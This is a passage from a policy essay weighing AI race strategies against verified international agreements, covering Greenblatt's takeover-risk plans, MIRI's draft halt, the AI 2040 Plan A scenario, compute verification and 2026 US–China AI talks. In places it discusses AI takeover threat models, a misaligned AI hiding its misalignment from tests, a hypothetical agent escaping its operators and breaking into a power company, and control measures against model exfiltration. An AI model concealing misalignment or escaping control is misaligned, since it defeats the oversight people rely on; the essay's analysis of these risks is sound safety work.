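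To the objection that a company may have a secret plan for keeping control, he replies that it would publish the plan, because a company that loses the race would much rather its competitor's AI stayed under control than took over the world. This is a good argument about incentives, and one country would pay to deflect an asteroid for the same reason. But it is not quite conclusive, since a company might keep a safety method secret if publishing it also revealed how to build a better model.

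As in the race models, the conclusion depends on how likely a disaster is. If the winner had only a 5% chance of losing control, many governments would take that risk to avoid losing to a dictatorship. A commenter on the essay saw the balance between these two dangers as the central disagreement, and guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25% but would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, without efforts to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. People who worry more about losing control usually think the catastrophe is more likely than the authoritarian rule.

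This objection also applies less to Aschenbrenner's plan than to Amodei's, because Aschenbrenner wants the lead in order to buy time for alignment. Tegmark would have to answer that the time isn't enough. He says a solution is highly unlikely to arrive in time if companies simply continue developing AI quickly, which leaves open what a well-used pause of several months might achieve.

His alternative is to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, at full speed, and to hold AGI to safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. A developer would have to show, in numbers, that the chance of losing control was tiny. For comparison, he says regulators require the chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for AGI, so for now the standard would amount to a ban.

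The idea is attractive because each country could adopt the rule for its own protection, without waiting for the other. The United States doesn't need a treaty to stop an American company from selling a dangerous drug. But such a drug harms mainly the people who take it, so a country that bans it loses nothing if its rivals don't. A country that banned AGI on its own would still be in danger from AGI built elsewhere. It would willingly adopt such a ban only if it believed, as Tegmark does, that a rival who built AGI first would gain no lasting advantage.

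### Would winning give lasting dominance?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede more to their opponents than Tegmark does. They begin with the usual argument for racing, in which each of two states does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower the values of some outcomes. The table shows each outcome's value to one of the two states. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

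| What the states do | Usual case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, which is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, if its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never makes it worse off and sometimes makes it better off, so a cautious government would still race.

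The argument works if mutual restraint is worth even slightly more (say, 3.1) than racing alone. Each state then does best by making the same choice as the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have reasons to believe mutual restraint is worth more, because they think cooperation has further benefits and because one state's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. But their case then depends on each state being able to trust the other to hold back, not on racing always being a bad idea.

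Their doubts about dominance are more persuasive. Besides pointing to copying and theft, they cite a paper by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who considered it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Wars depend heavily on having large numbers of weapons, so a state with a brilliant drone design would still have to build a million drones. Robotics might eventually remove this limit, but the winner would need that to happen before its rival caught up. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, likewise thinks a nuclear-armed state could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

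An intelligence explosion could overturn all of this, because nobody can predict what a system far beyond human ability might invent. But it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI couldn't use it to dominate others.

Protection also has to last. The first AGI might be safe and a later one not, and a group that can't misuse AI this year might be able to in ten years. If a protective leader left a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over 30 years would be about 45%. A leader who wins the race therefore still needs either permanent superiority over everyone else or rules that they accept.

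Misuse and war would remain dangers even if AI were aligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower ones: a series of disruptions that together bring down society, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines that each follow instructions. These dangers don't count against the third premise, which is only about misalignment.

### Would a rival accept it?

Both leadership plans are easier to carry out if China doesn't try to stop them. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about this. He seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either intimidate China into accepting American rules or disarm it with acceptable losses.

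China might do nothing drastic. Its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power would hesitate to attack another over a group of data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a smaller shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, which is when Aschenbrenner wanted to pause.

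Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept Amodei's bargain unless they believed that American AI would soon make resistance hopeless. But that belief would also give them a strong reason to steal the models or sabotage the data centres while they still could. The bargain could still work if the offer were generous and the threat built up slowly, but a sudden leap in AI would make that harder.

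Relying on one careful leader also requires trust in the winner. A state that expects to become all-powerful can promise to share the benefits, but once it has won, nobody can make it keep the promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when the leading state can't credibly commit itself in advance. Outside inspection or giving the rival a share of control from the start could help, but both would require an agreement with the rival.

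Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that rival states deter each other by threatening to disable any project that approaches superintelligence, first with covert sabotage and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but not permanently, because algorithms also improve outside large data centres. If the threats worked, they would stop a careful leader as well as a careless one.

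It is unclear whether China is racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, that many advanced models were free to download, and that governments had invested relatively little. Rendall and colleagues agree, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence came almost entirely from American sources. They fear that an American sprint would push China into such a race.

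If they are right, the United States could spend much of its lead on safety at little risk, because a rival that isn't trying to overtake it wouldn't use the delay to do so. That supports Aschenbrenner's proposal to spend the lead on safety but undermines his case for racing to build one. However, Chinese companies are close behind either way, and a government can change its mind in less than seven months. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, because it talks about global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment.

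### Inventing a safe method and giving it away

A state can also invent a safe method and give it to its rivals. This requires less of other states than a treaty does, and the state doesn't need to dominate them. In the four-developer example, a leader that becomes perfectly safe and persuades two of the other three to copy it reduces the chance of a catastrophe to 5%.

The usual precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States described it to the Soviet Union in the 1960s because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, even though it had no wish to strengthen the Soviet arsenal. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to alignment, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They expect that if one state finds a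 solution and shares it, other states will adopt it.

Ding, who has studied American attempts to help other nuclear powers make their weapons safer, argues that simple safeguards are easier to share than complex ones. Experts can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but more complex safeguards depend on practical know-how that people learn by working together. Governments are reluctant to allow that kind of contact between their weapons scientists. The lock was a relatively simple safeguard, so it is weak evidence about anything much more complicated.

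Some AI safety work is also easy to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give testing procedures, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms as examples. Alignment research is harder to separate, as are methods for supervising very capable systems and for making AI more reliable. A better understanding of what happens inside a model might help its developer control it and also build a stronger one. A government may therefore refuse to share the methods that would prevent the most harm.

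Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing safety methods through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing a method's principles without its sensitive details. They also think countries outside the rivalry could develop safety methods for everyone, though the countries with the most advanced AI are currently in it. LawZero, which has Canadian and German funding, comes close to this. A method from Montreal would at least not come from an American company that competes with Chinese ones, but Canada and Germany are American allies, and Beijing might view the method no differently.

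Giving away a safety method doesn't ensure that others will use it. The Soviet Union could add a lock to its weapons without falling behind in anything that mattered to it, but an AI developer might skip a safe training method if it added ten months. The inventor would then have to offer something in return for a promise to use the method, and would want a way to check that the promise was being kept.

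## The case for a verified agreement that buys time

A safe method has to be found before anyone can share it, and supporters of a verified agreement think nobody will find one in time unless the AI race slows down. Their argument has three premises.

1. Alignment needs years of work, which racing developers won't have.
2. No company or state can gain those years by itself.
3. An agreement that each side can check would supply them.

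The argument fails if any of these three premises is wrong, whereas some premises of the technical case can substitute for others. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the whole argument would have only about a 34% chance. But the premises can be partly true, since an agreement that gained two years rather than ten would still be worth having. None of them covers whether researchers would use the extra time well.

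### Why a few months may not be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about AI, argued in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published that making AI safe will take years. His best reason is that some failures stay hidden. Engineers usually improve a product by finding a fault, fixing it and testing again. But an AI that knew it was misaligned might conceal this for as long as it needed to, so a developer could fix every fault the tests revealed and still have a system that would act against people.

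He also expects developers to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and to stop and start again after some of those changes. Four five-month stops would take 20 months, almost three times the current American lead.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that even ten years would be enough, and thinks they probably wouldn't be if only people did the research. He is more hopeful about a few years in which a billion aligned AIs do research at 100 times human speed. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, call relying on AIs to do the research an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that the first AI systems as capable as people could solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Either kind would also have to be aligned, or at least under control, before anyone could use its work. This disagreement explains much of the difference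 between the agreements that MIRI and Kokotajlo want.

Whether one country could gain the time alone depends partly on how much its rivals copy from it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. If Chinese companies worked at half speed without new American models to learn from, they would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap, which would be useful but far less than ten years.

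### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how likely AI is to take over in five situations in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). The situations differ in political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do about the danger, and therefore in how long developers can spend on safety.

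| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time gained for safety | Estimated risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many states, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Between A and D |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Little or none | 45% |
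| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French centre CeSIA, describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. It also reports that Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, because an estimate of 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan.

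These figures are Greenblatt's judgement alone. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that he was the second most accurate of 413 entrants at forecasting AI in 2025, so his opinion deserves some weight. But nobody can check a forecast of an AI takeover against a year of results, and his figure for Plan A nearly tripled in less than a year.

The estimates also don't isolate the effect of a treaty. Companies and governments that could agree on Plan A would be taking the danger seriously, so they would probably be more careful even if the treaty gained no time. Some of the fall from 45% to 19% would come from that extra care.

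If the numbers are taken at face value, safety is possible without an agreement, since even Plan D leaves a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover. An agreement would still greatly improve the odds, by 26 percentage points on the newer figures. But moving from Plan E to Plan D would reduce the risk of a takeover by 30 points, if the estimate for Plan E still stands, and would require only a small team with some computing power in each company. Plans B and C would reduce the risk further without asking China for anything.

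The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If the chance is 10% and the alternative is Plan D, the prospect of a treaty lowers the overall risk from 45% to about 42%. Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work to advance Plans C and D, which depend above all on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

His estimates therefore support giving priority to technical work. They offer much less support for the view that technical work will be enough, because a 45% risk of takeover is appalling. Companies could certainly do better. The CeSIA essay cites ratings by SaferAI, which scores how companies manage risk. Anthropic's score was the highest at 35%, but a company could reach 59% by adopting every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry, which wouldn't require a treaty or a scientific breakthrough.

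### MIRI's draft: a halt

Scher and colleagues would stop progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using the AI they already have. Their agreement would work like this.

1. The United States and China form a council that runs the agreement, and they bring in as many other countries as they can. Each can also check on the other independently.
2. Governments track down existing AI chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, has to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
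3. Inspectors check whether the chips are running old models or training new ones. Training above 10^24 operations is illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 it needs approval and supervision, and below 10^22 it is free.
4. Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would help people evade the inspectors. In supervised training runs, developers can use only approved methods.
5. Countries that stay outside can't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tries to build superintelligence anyway, members start with diplomacy and sanctions and can go as far as disrupting the project.

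The 16-chip limit fits the ban on large training runs quite well. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating would need far more chips to finish much sooner.

The research ban is the part most likely to offend people, and Scher and colleagues say they aren't excited about it either. They include it because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 now, about 60 times what went into DeepSeek-R1, so the limit on computing would hardly restrict anything. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Enforcing the ban might be easier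 than it sounds, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.

The draft may already be out of date in one respect. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, so a new draft would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

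### AI 2040: slower progress and open research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by about ten years. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are two of its six named authors, so their estimates of how well Plan A would work are not independent.

The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a guide by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that in it the United States makes only good decisions while every other country behaves realistically.

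| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| By about 2029 | The US president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their computing power, and all new training stops for a time. |
| Next few years | The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes. Companies publish their research but not their finished models, and both governments raise a shared limit on capability at the same pace. |
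| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. |
| 2040 | Governments are confident that their AI is aligned, and superintelligence follows. |

Publishing all AI research could help slow the technology down by letting countries see each other's work and agree to ban whatever worries them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts this in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". A company that has to publish its discoveries also has less reason to pay for them, since its competitors get them free. AI would then improve mainly through the use of more chips, which inspectors can count.

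The AI Futures Project rejects a permanent halt mainly because it expects any agreement to collapse eventually. It would rather use the years before then to build fairly capable AI under supervision than wait and then race anyway. A long halt would also give cheats more time, and they would need less and less hardware as technology improved. But according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group says people should prefer a halt if they think the deal would last and that more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety. Plan A also lets the pause in the mid-2030s continue indefinitely if alignment turns out to be harder than expected. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

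### What inspectors could check, and what they could miss

Both designs start with chips because chips are physical objects that frontier AI needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in places that the United States or China can control. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres.

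Knowing where a data centre is doesn't reveal what it is used for, and neither government would let its rival read all the data going in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 proposal, would put a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each device calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data even slightly. An auditor can later select some of the traffic, and the operator must send the original data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes and that the work was legal, without showing the auditor the contents. An operator who had secretly trained a model could not send it out through those cables without leaving evidence.

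The operator might still smuggle information out by varying the timing of messages or hiding it inside innocent ones, so the proposal includes another device to scrub the traffic. According to Astral Codex Ten's guide, the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. The AI Futures Project estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that the checks would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The world spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so the checks would add at most about $10 billion a year.

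None of this helps with a data centre that nobody knows about, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* treats as out of scope. The AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

The danger from hidden chips depends on what everyone else is doing. In *AI 2040*, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, so a hidden stock that began as 1.5% of the total would make up only 0.015% unless the cheats could add to it, and the legal projects would stay far ahead. Under MIRI's halt, the hidden chips might be the only ones training more capable AI. Scher and colleagues therefore focus on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total, and want governments to find the old chips instead of waiting for new ones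 to outnumber them.

Chip inspections also can't cover everything a government might want to limit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Two states could therefore check how companies train a model without agreeing to inspect the drones that use it.

### If somebody finds a way to use fewer chips

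The approach fails if a small group can build dangerous AI with ordinary hardware. In the online debate after AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that open research makes this more likely, because most past breakthroughs built on ideas others had freely shared. The commenter wants to stop researchers from sharing advances, even with each other.

Another participant replied with a rough guess that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a great deal of computing power. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* pointed out that people have tried brain-like designs for a while without success, which suggests that making them work is hard, though a breakthrough needs to happen only once.

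The AI Futures Project says that Plan A slows research, but one of the plan's authors has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing, because openness alone would not discourage companies enough. A critic doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. In the critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset, and its model then seems subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of other complaints. By the time it makes any progress with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the method.

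The same critic would prefer to destroy much of the world's stock of AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments are better at controlling buildings than at judging training methods, and rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project replied that this could be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a bigger threat if nobody else had advanced AI.

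No version of the agreement removes this danger. MIRI's ban on research would make a breakthrough less likely, but Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust to a new kind of AI that needed far less computing.

### A faster race if the deal collapses

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous. His *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* starts from the scenario's numbers. Computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also use every published algorithm it had banned, and many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

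The AI Futures Project is aware of this problem and proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. If either country cheated, both would lose the extra computing power they had built since the deal.

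Davidson doubts that anyone could detect cheating and destroy the data centres within hours, and doubts even more that a government would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works when both sides hold back, but this plan works only if the victim of cheating attacks, knowing it will lose its own data centres too. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of an AI takeoff might be the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts.

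Whether the deal is worth this danger depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of disaster is 10% if the deal lasts and 80% if it collapses into a sprint. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 45% should accept it if the chance of collapse is below 50%, while someone who puts that risk at 20% should accept it only if the chance of collapse is below about 14%. So people who are fairly optimistic about alignment have a good reason to oppose Plan A, even if they think it would probably work.

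Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, which would be much easier than persuading anyone to destroy them. One Forethought reader replied that algorithms are less predictable than chips and harder to govern. Davidson accepts that systems which use more computing power and reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that don't write out their reasoning, and isn't sure which approach is better overall.

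MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same weakness. It lets countries keep their chips and factories, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country breaking the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If governments had scrapped the hardware, that country might need a decade or more.

### What Washington would give up

Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these concessions are the most likely to attract Beijing and also the most likely to make Washington refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to contain China.

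The United States would give up much of its lead under the deal. In Davidson's figures, it starts with about 80% of the world's AI computing power and China with 8%, but by 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%. Each country also keeps its old chips in storage, so if both sides destroyed the new data centres, the American advantage would return to ten to one, though China would keep everything it had learned. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, but he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of that outcome.

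China might also refuse. The critical review puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists many industries where China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. A confident government may not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid decline. The AI Futures Project replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China caught up. That is true, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time.

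MIRI's proposed halt would involve sharing less technology, because nobody would be allowed to advance. The United States would still lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the proposal's drawbacks.

### Power, privacy and lost benefits

If most work depends on AI, whoever can inspect the data centres can watch nearly everything. The critical review points out that *AI 2040* guarantees full privacy for only 100,000 H100-equivalent chips worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion for uses without that guarantee. It also criticises the deal for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one example from the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree.

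The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A could work with far more privacy, and that it would accept a better way of settling disputes if someone proposed one. It also thinks the alternatives concentrate power more, because a few companies or officials would control the best AI without oversight. Scher and colleagues warn that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. These replies are reasonable, but they don't address an objection from one participant in the debate, that any group of governments able to carry out the plan could drop the parts that protect the public and keep the parts that give the governments power.

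Delay would also postpone the benefits of advanced AI, which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose these benefits start only with superintelligence, and people value them 3% less for each year they have to wait. Waiting ten years then cuts their value by about 26%. On Greenblatt's newer figures, Plan A raises the chance of getting them from 55% to 81%, which is just enough to make the wait worthwhile. A 30-year halt would cut their value by 60%, and not even perfect safety would make up for that. But this calculation understates the case for a halt, because it leaves out that a takeover would also destroy everything people already have.

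People would give up much less during the delay if they could use powerful AI. In *AI 2040*, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and a payment to every citizen replaces most wages. Under MIRI's draft, people would have only today's AI and specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Kokotajlo thinks even today's AI would change the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years.

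### What researchers would do with the years

An agreement doesn't align AI by itself. In the earlier example, alignment needs two years of work that has to happen in sequence, plus work that would take today's field eight years but that more researchers could finish sooner. A ten-year agreement would give the present field just enough time. A five-year agreement would require a field 2.7 times as large, and a three-year agreement would require one eight times as large. More funding would shorten the agreement needed, but in this example it wouldn't remove the need for one.

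How much researchers could learn also depends on what the agreement lets them build. Under MIRI's limits, they could study existing models and work on theory, but they couldn't test a method on anything much more capable. That would make it hard to reach a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, which is one of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt. One commenter would use a longer halt to make people more intelligent before anyone tried again. The AI Futures Project replied that this would take at least 40 years to make a large difference to the whole population.

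Plan A allows more experiments and accepts more risk. Researchers would first have to show they can control AI as capable as the best human experts, even if it is misaligned. They would keep it in data centres with connections so slow that copying the model out would take decades. AI from other companies and countries would monitor it, and people would keep trying to break the defences. Without a race, developers could also insist that the AI's reasoning be readable.

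Researchers would then build deliberately misaligned systems to learn how they behave and how to catch them. The aim would be to develop AI systems that do alignment research honestly instead of faking it. People could give those systems the larger problem, which might be to replace today's opaque AI with a design that mathematicians can prove things about. Meanwhile, humans would have to decide whose values the AI should follow, because more computing power won't settle that question.

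Much of this work would be useful even without a treaty. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft programme for a responsible leading company under Plan C, in which the company has only months. A foundation that pays for such research now doesn't have to predict whether the United States and China will reach a deal.

An agreement could also reduce the money available for safety. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* points out that the scenario barely explains why anyone would fund enough alignment research. Companies pay for research partly to beat their competitors, and a rule that makes them publish everything weakens that motive for both safety research and more dangerous work. Governments would have to fund safety research themselves or make companies fund it.

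Governments need to fund the inspection equipment even earlier. If they started developing it only after signing, they would rely on human inspectors and intelligence services for the first year or two, when each side had the least reason to trust the other.

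## What rivals have agreed, and whether they could agree on more

Plan A and MIRI's halt would both require far more trust than the United States and China have now. But their governments started talking about AI in 2026, and the results of those talks are the best available test of the claim that the two countries can't cooperate.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university. Officials held the first of these talks in September, during trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed.

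Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. In item seven of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next meeting in November.

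*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which is nearly identical, except that the meeting is due "by" November and the subject is "Super Intelligence". That is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the text is less dramatic than it sounds. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout.

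In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

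| Item | What is public | Place on the ladder of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | Exchange of information |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects the two sides to compare practices | Exchange of information |
| Incident channel | A direct line for alerts about serious incidents | Hotline |
| Military crisis communication | A promise to conclude a memorandum soon, not specific to AI | Hotline |
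| Human control of military AI | Bessent's description | Closest to a common standard, but with no published rule to enforce |

These are all modest forms of cooperation, and neither government has accepted a limit on how it develops AI. Neither appears to have published results from the November dialogue. Still, the two countries have discussed the dangers of advanced AI, which someone in 2024 could have believed they would never do.

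The talks are also vulnerable because they are tied to trade. The treasury secretary has led them on the US side, and China's commerce ministry describes the September meeting as part of the trade consultations. This connection gives the talks powerful sponsors and regular meetings, but a fight over tariffs could stop them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries last.

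### What a warning is worth

The incident channel is the most concrete of these agreements, but its rules are still vague. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert had still not been made public in mid-November.

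Suppose an American AI agent escapes its operators' control and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing think there is a 50% chance that the break-in was deliberate. The Americans call to say it was an accident. If they would make that call after 80% of real accidents and 60% of deliberate break-ins, it should lower the officials' estimate only to 43%.

A better message would include technical details that help the power company stop the agent. If the Americans would send them after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the estimate should fall to 11%. (All these figures are invented.) So the channel is much more useful if both sides decide in advance what to send and have engineers ready to send it. But the most convincing details might reveal how the American system works.

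A communication channel between rivals also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A channel that works for small incidents could fail in a serious one, when at least one government is angry.

None of this makes an AI system better aligned. But the channel could limit the damage from a misaligned system and might prevent a war over one, and a research programme can't do either, however well funded.

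### Human control of military AI

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the military understanding in two ways in the same interview. In the broader version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the narrower one, AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target during a battle would violate the broader version but probably not the narrower one.

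The Chinese account is more general. In *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

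The understanding would also be very hard to check. An inspector who examines a missile battery can see that it has a button for a human to press, but not whether the software would wait for anyone to press it. Even if the software does wait, an officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation has little control over the decision. The understanding is still useful, because neither government would want a faulty program to start a war, so each has its own reason to apply the rule to its forces.

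### Signs in both directions

Some people in China's political establishment are clearly worried about losing control of AI. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

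Chinese officials who want to argue for limits can now cite an essay in the party's own journal. The essay is not policy, though, and a country behind in a race has an extra reason to recommend restraint.

But Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he said the United States opposed global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the same day more positively, but adds that the two presidents discussed superintelligence without going into what it means.

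Both governments are also tightening control over their technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The American measures are meant to slow a rival. China's may partly be meant to do the same, but its commerce ministry also said they were meant to prevent misuse. A government that has a list of dangerous AI technologies and an office that licenses them already has part of what it would need to enforce a shared standard.

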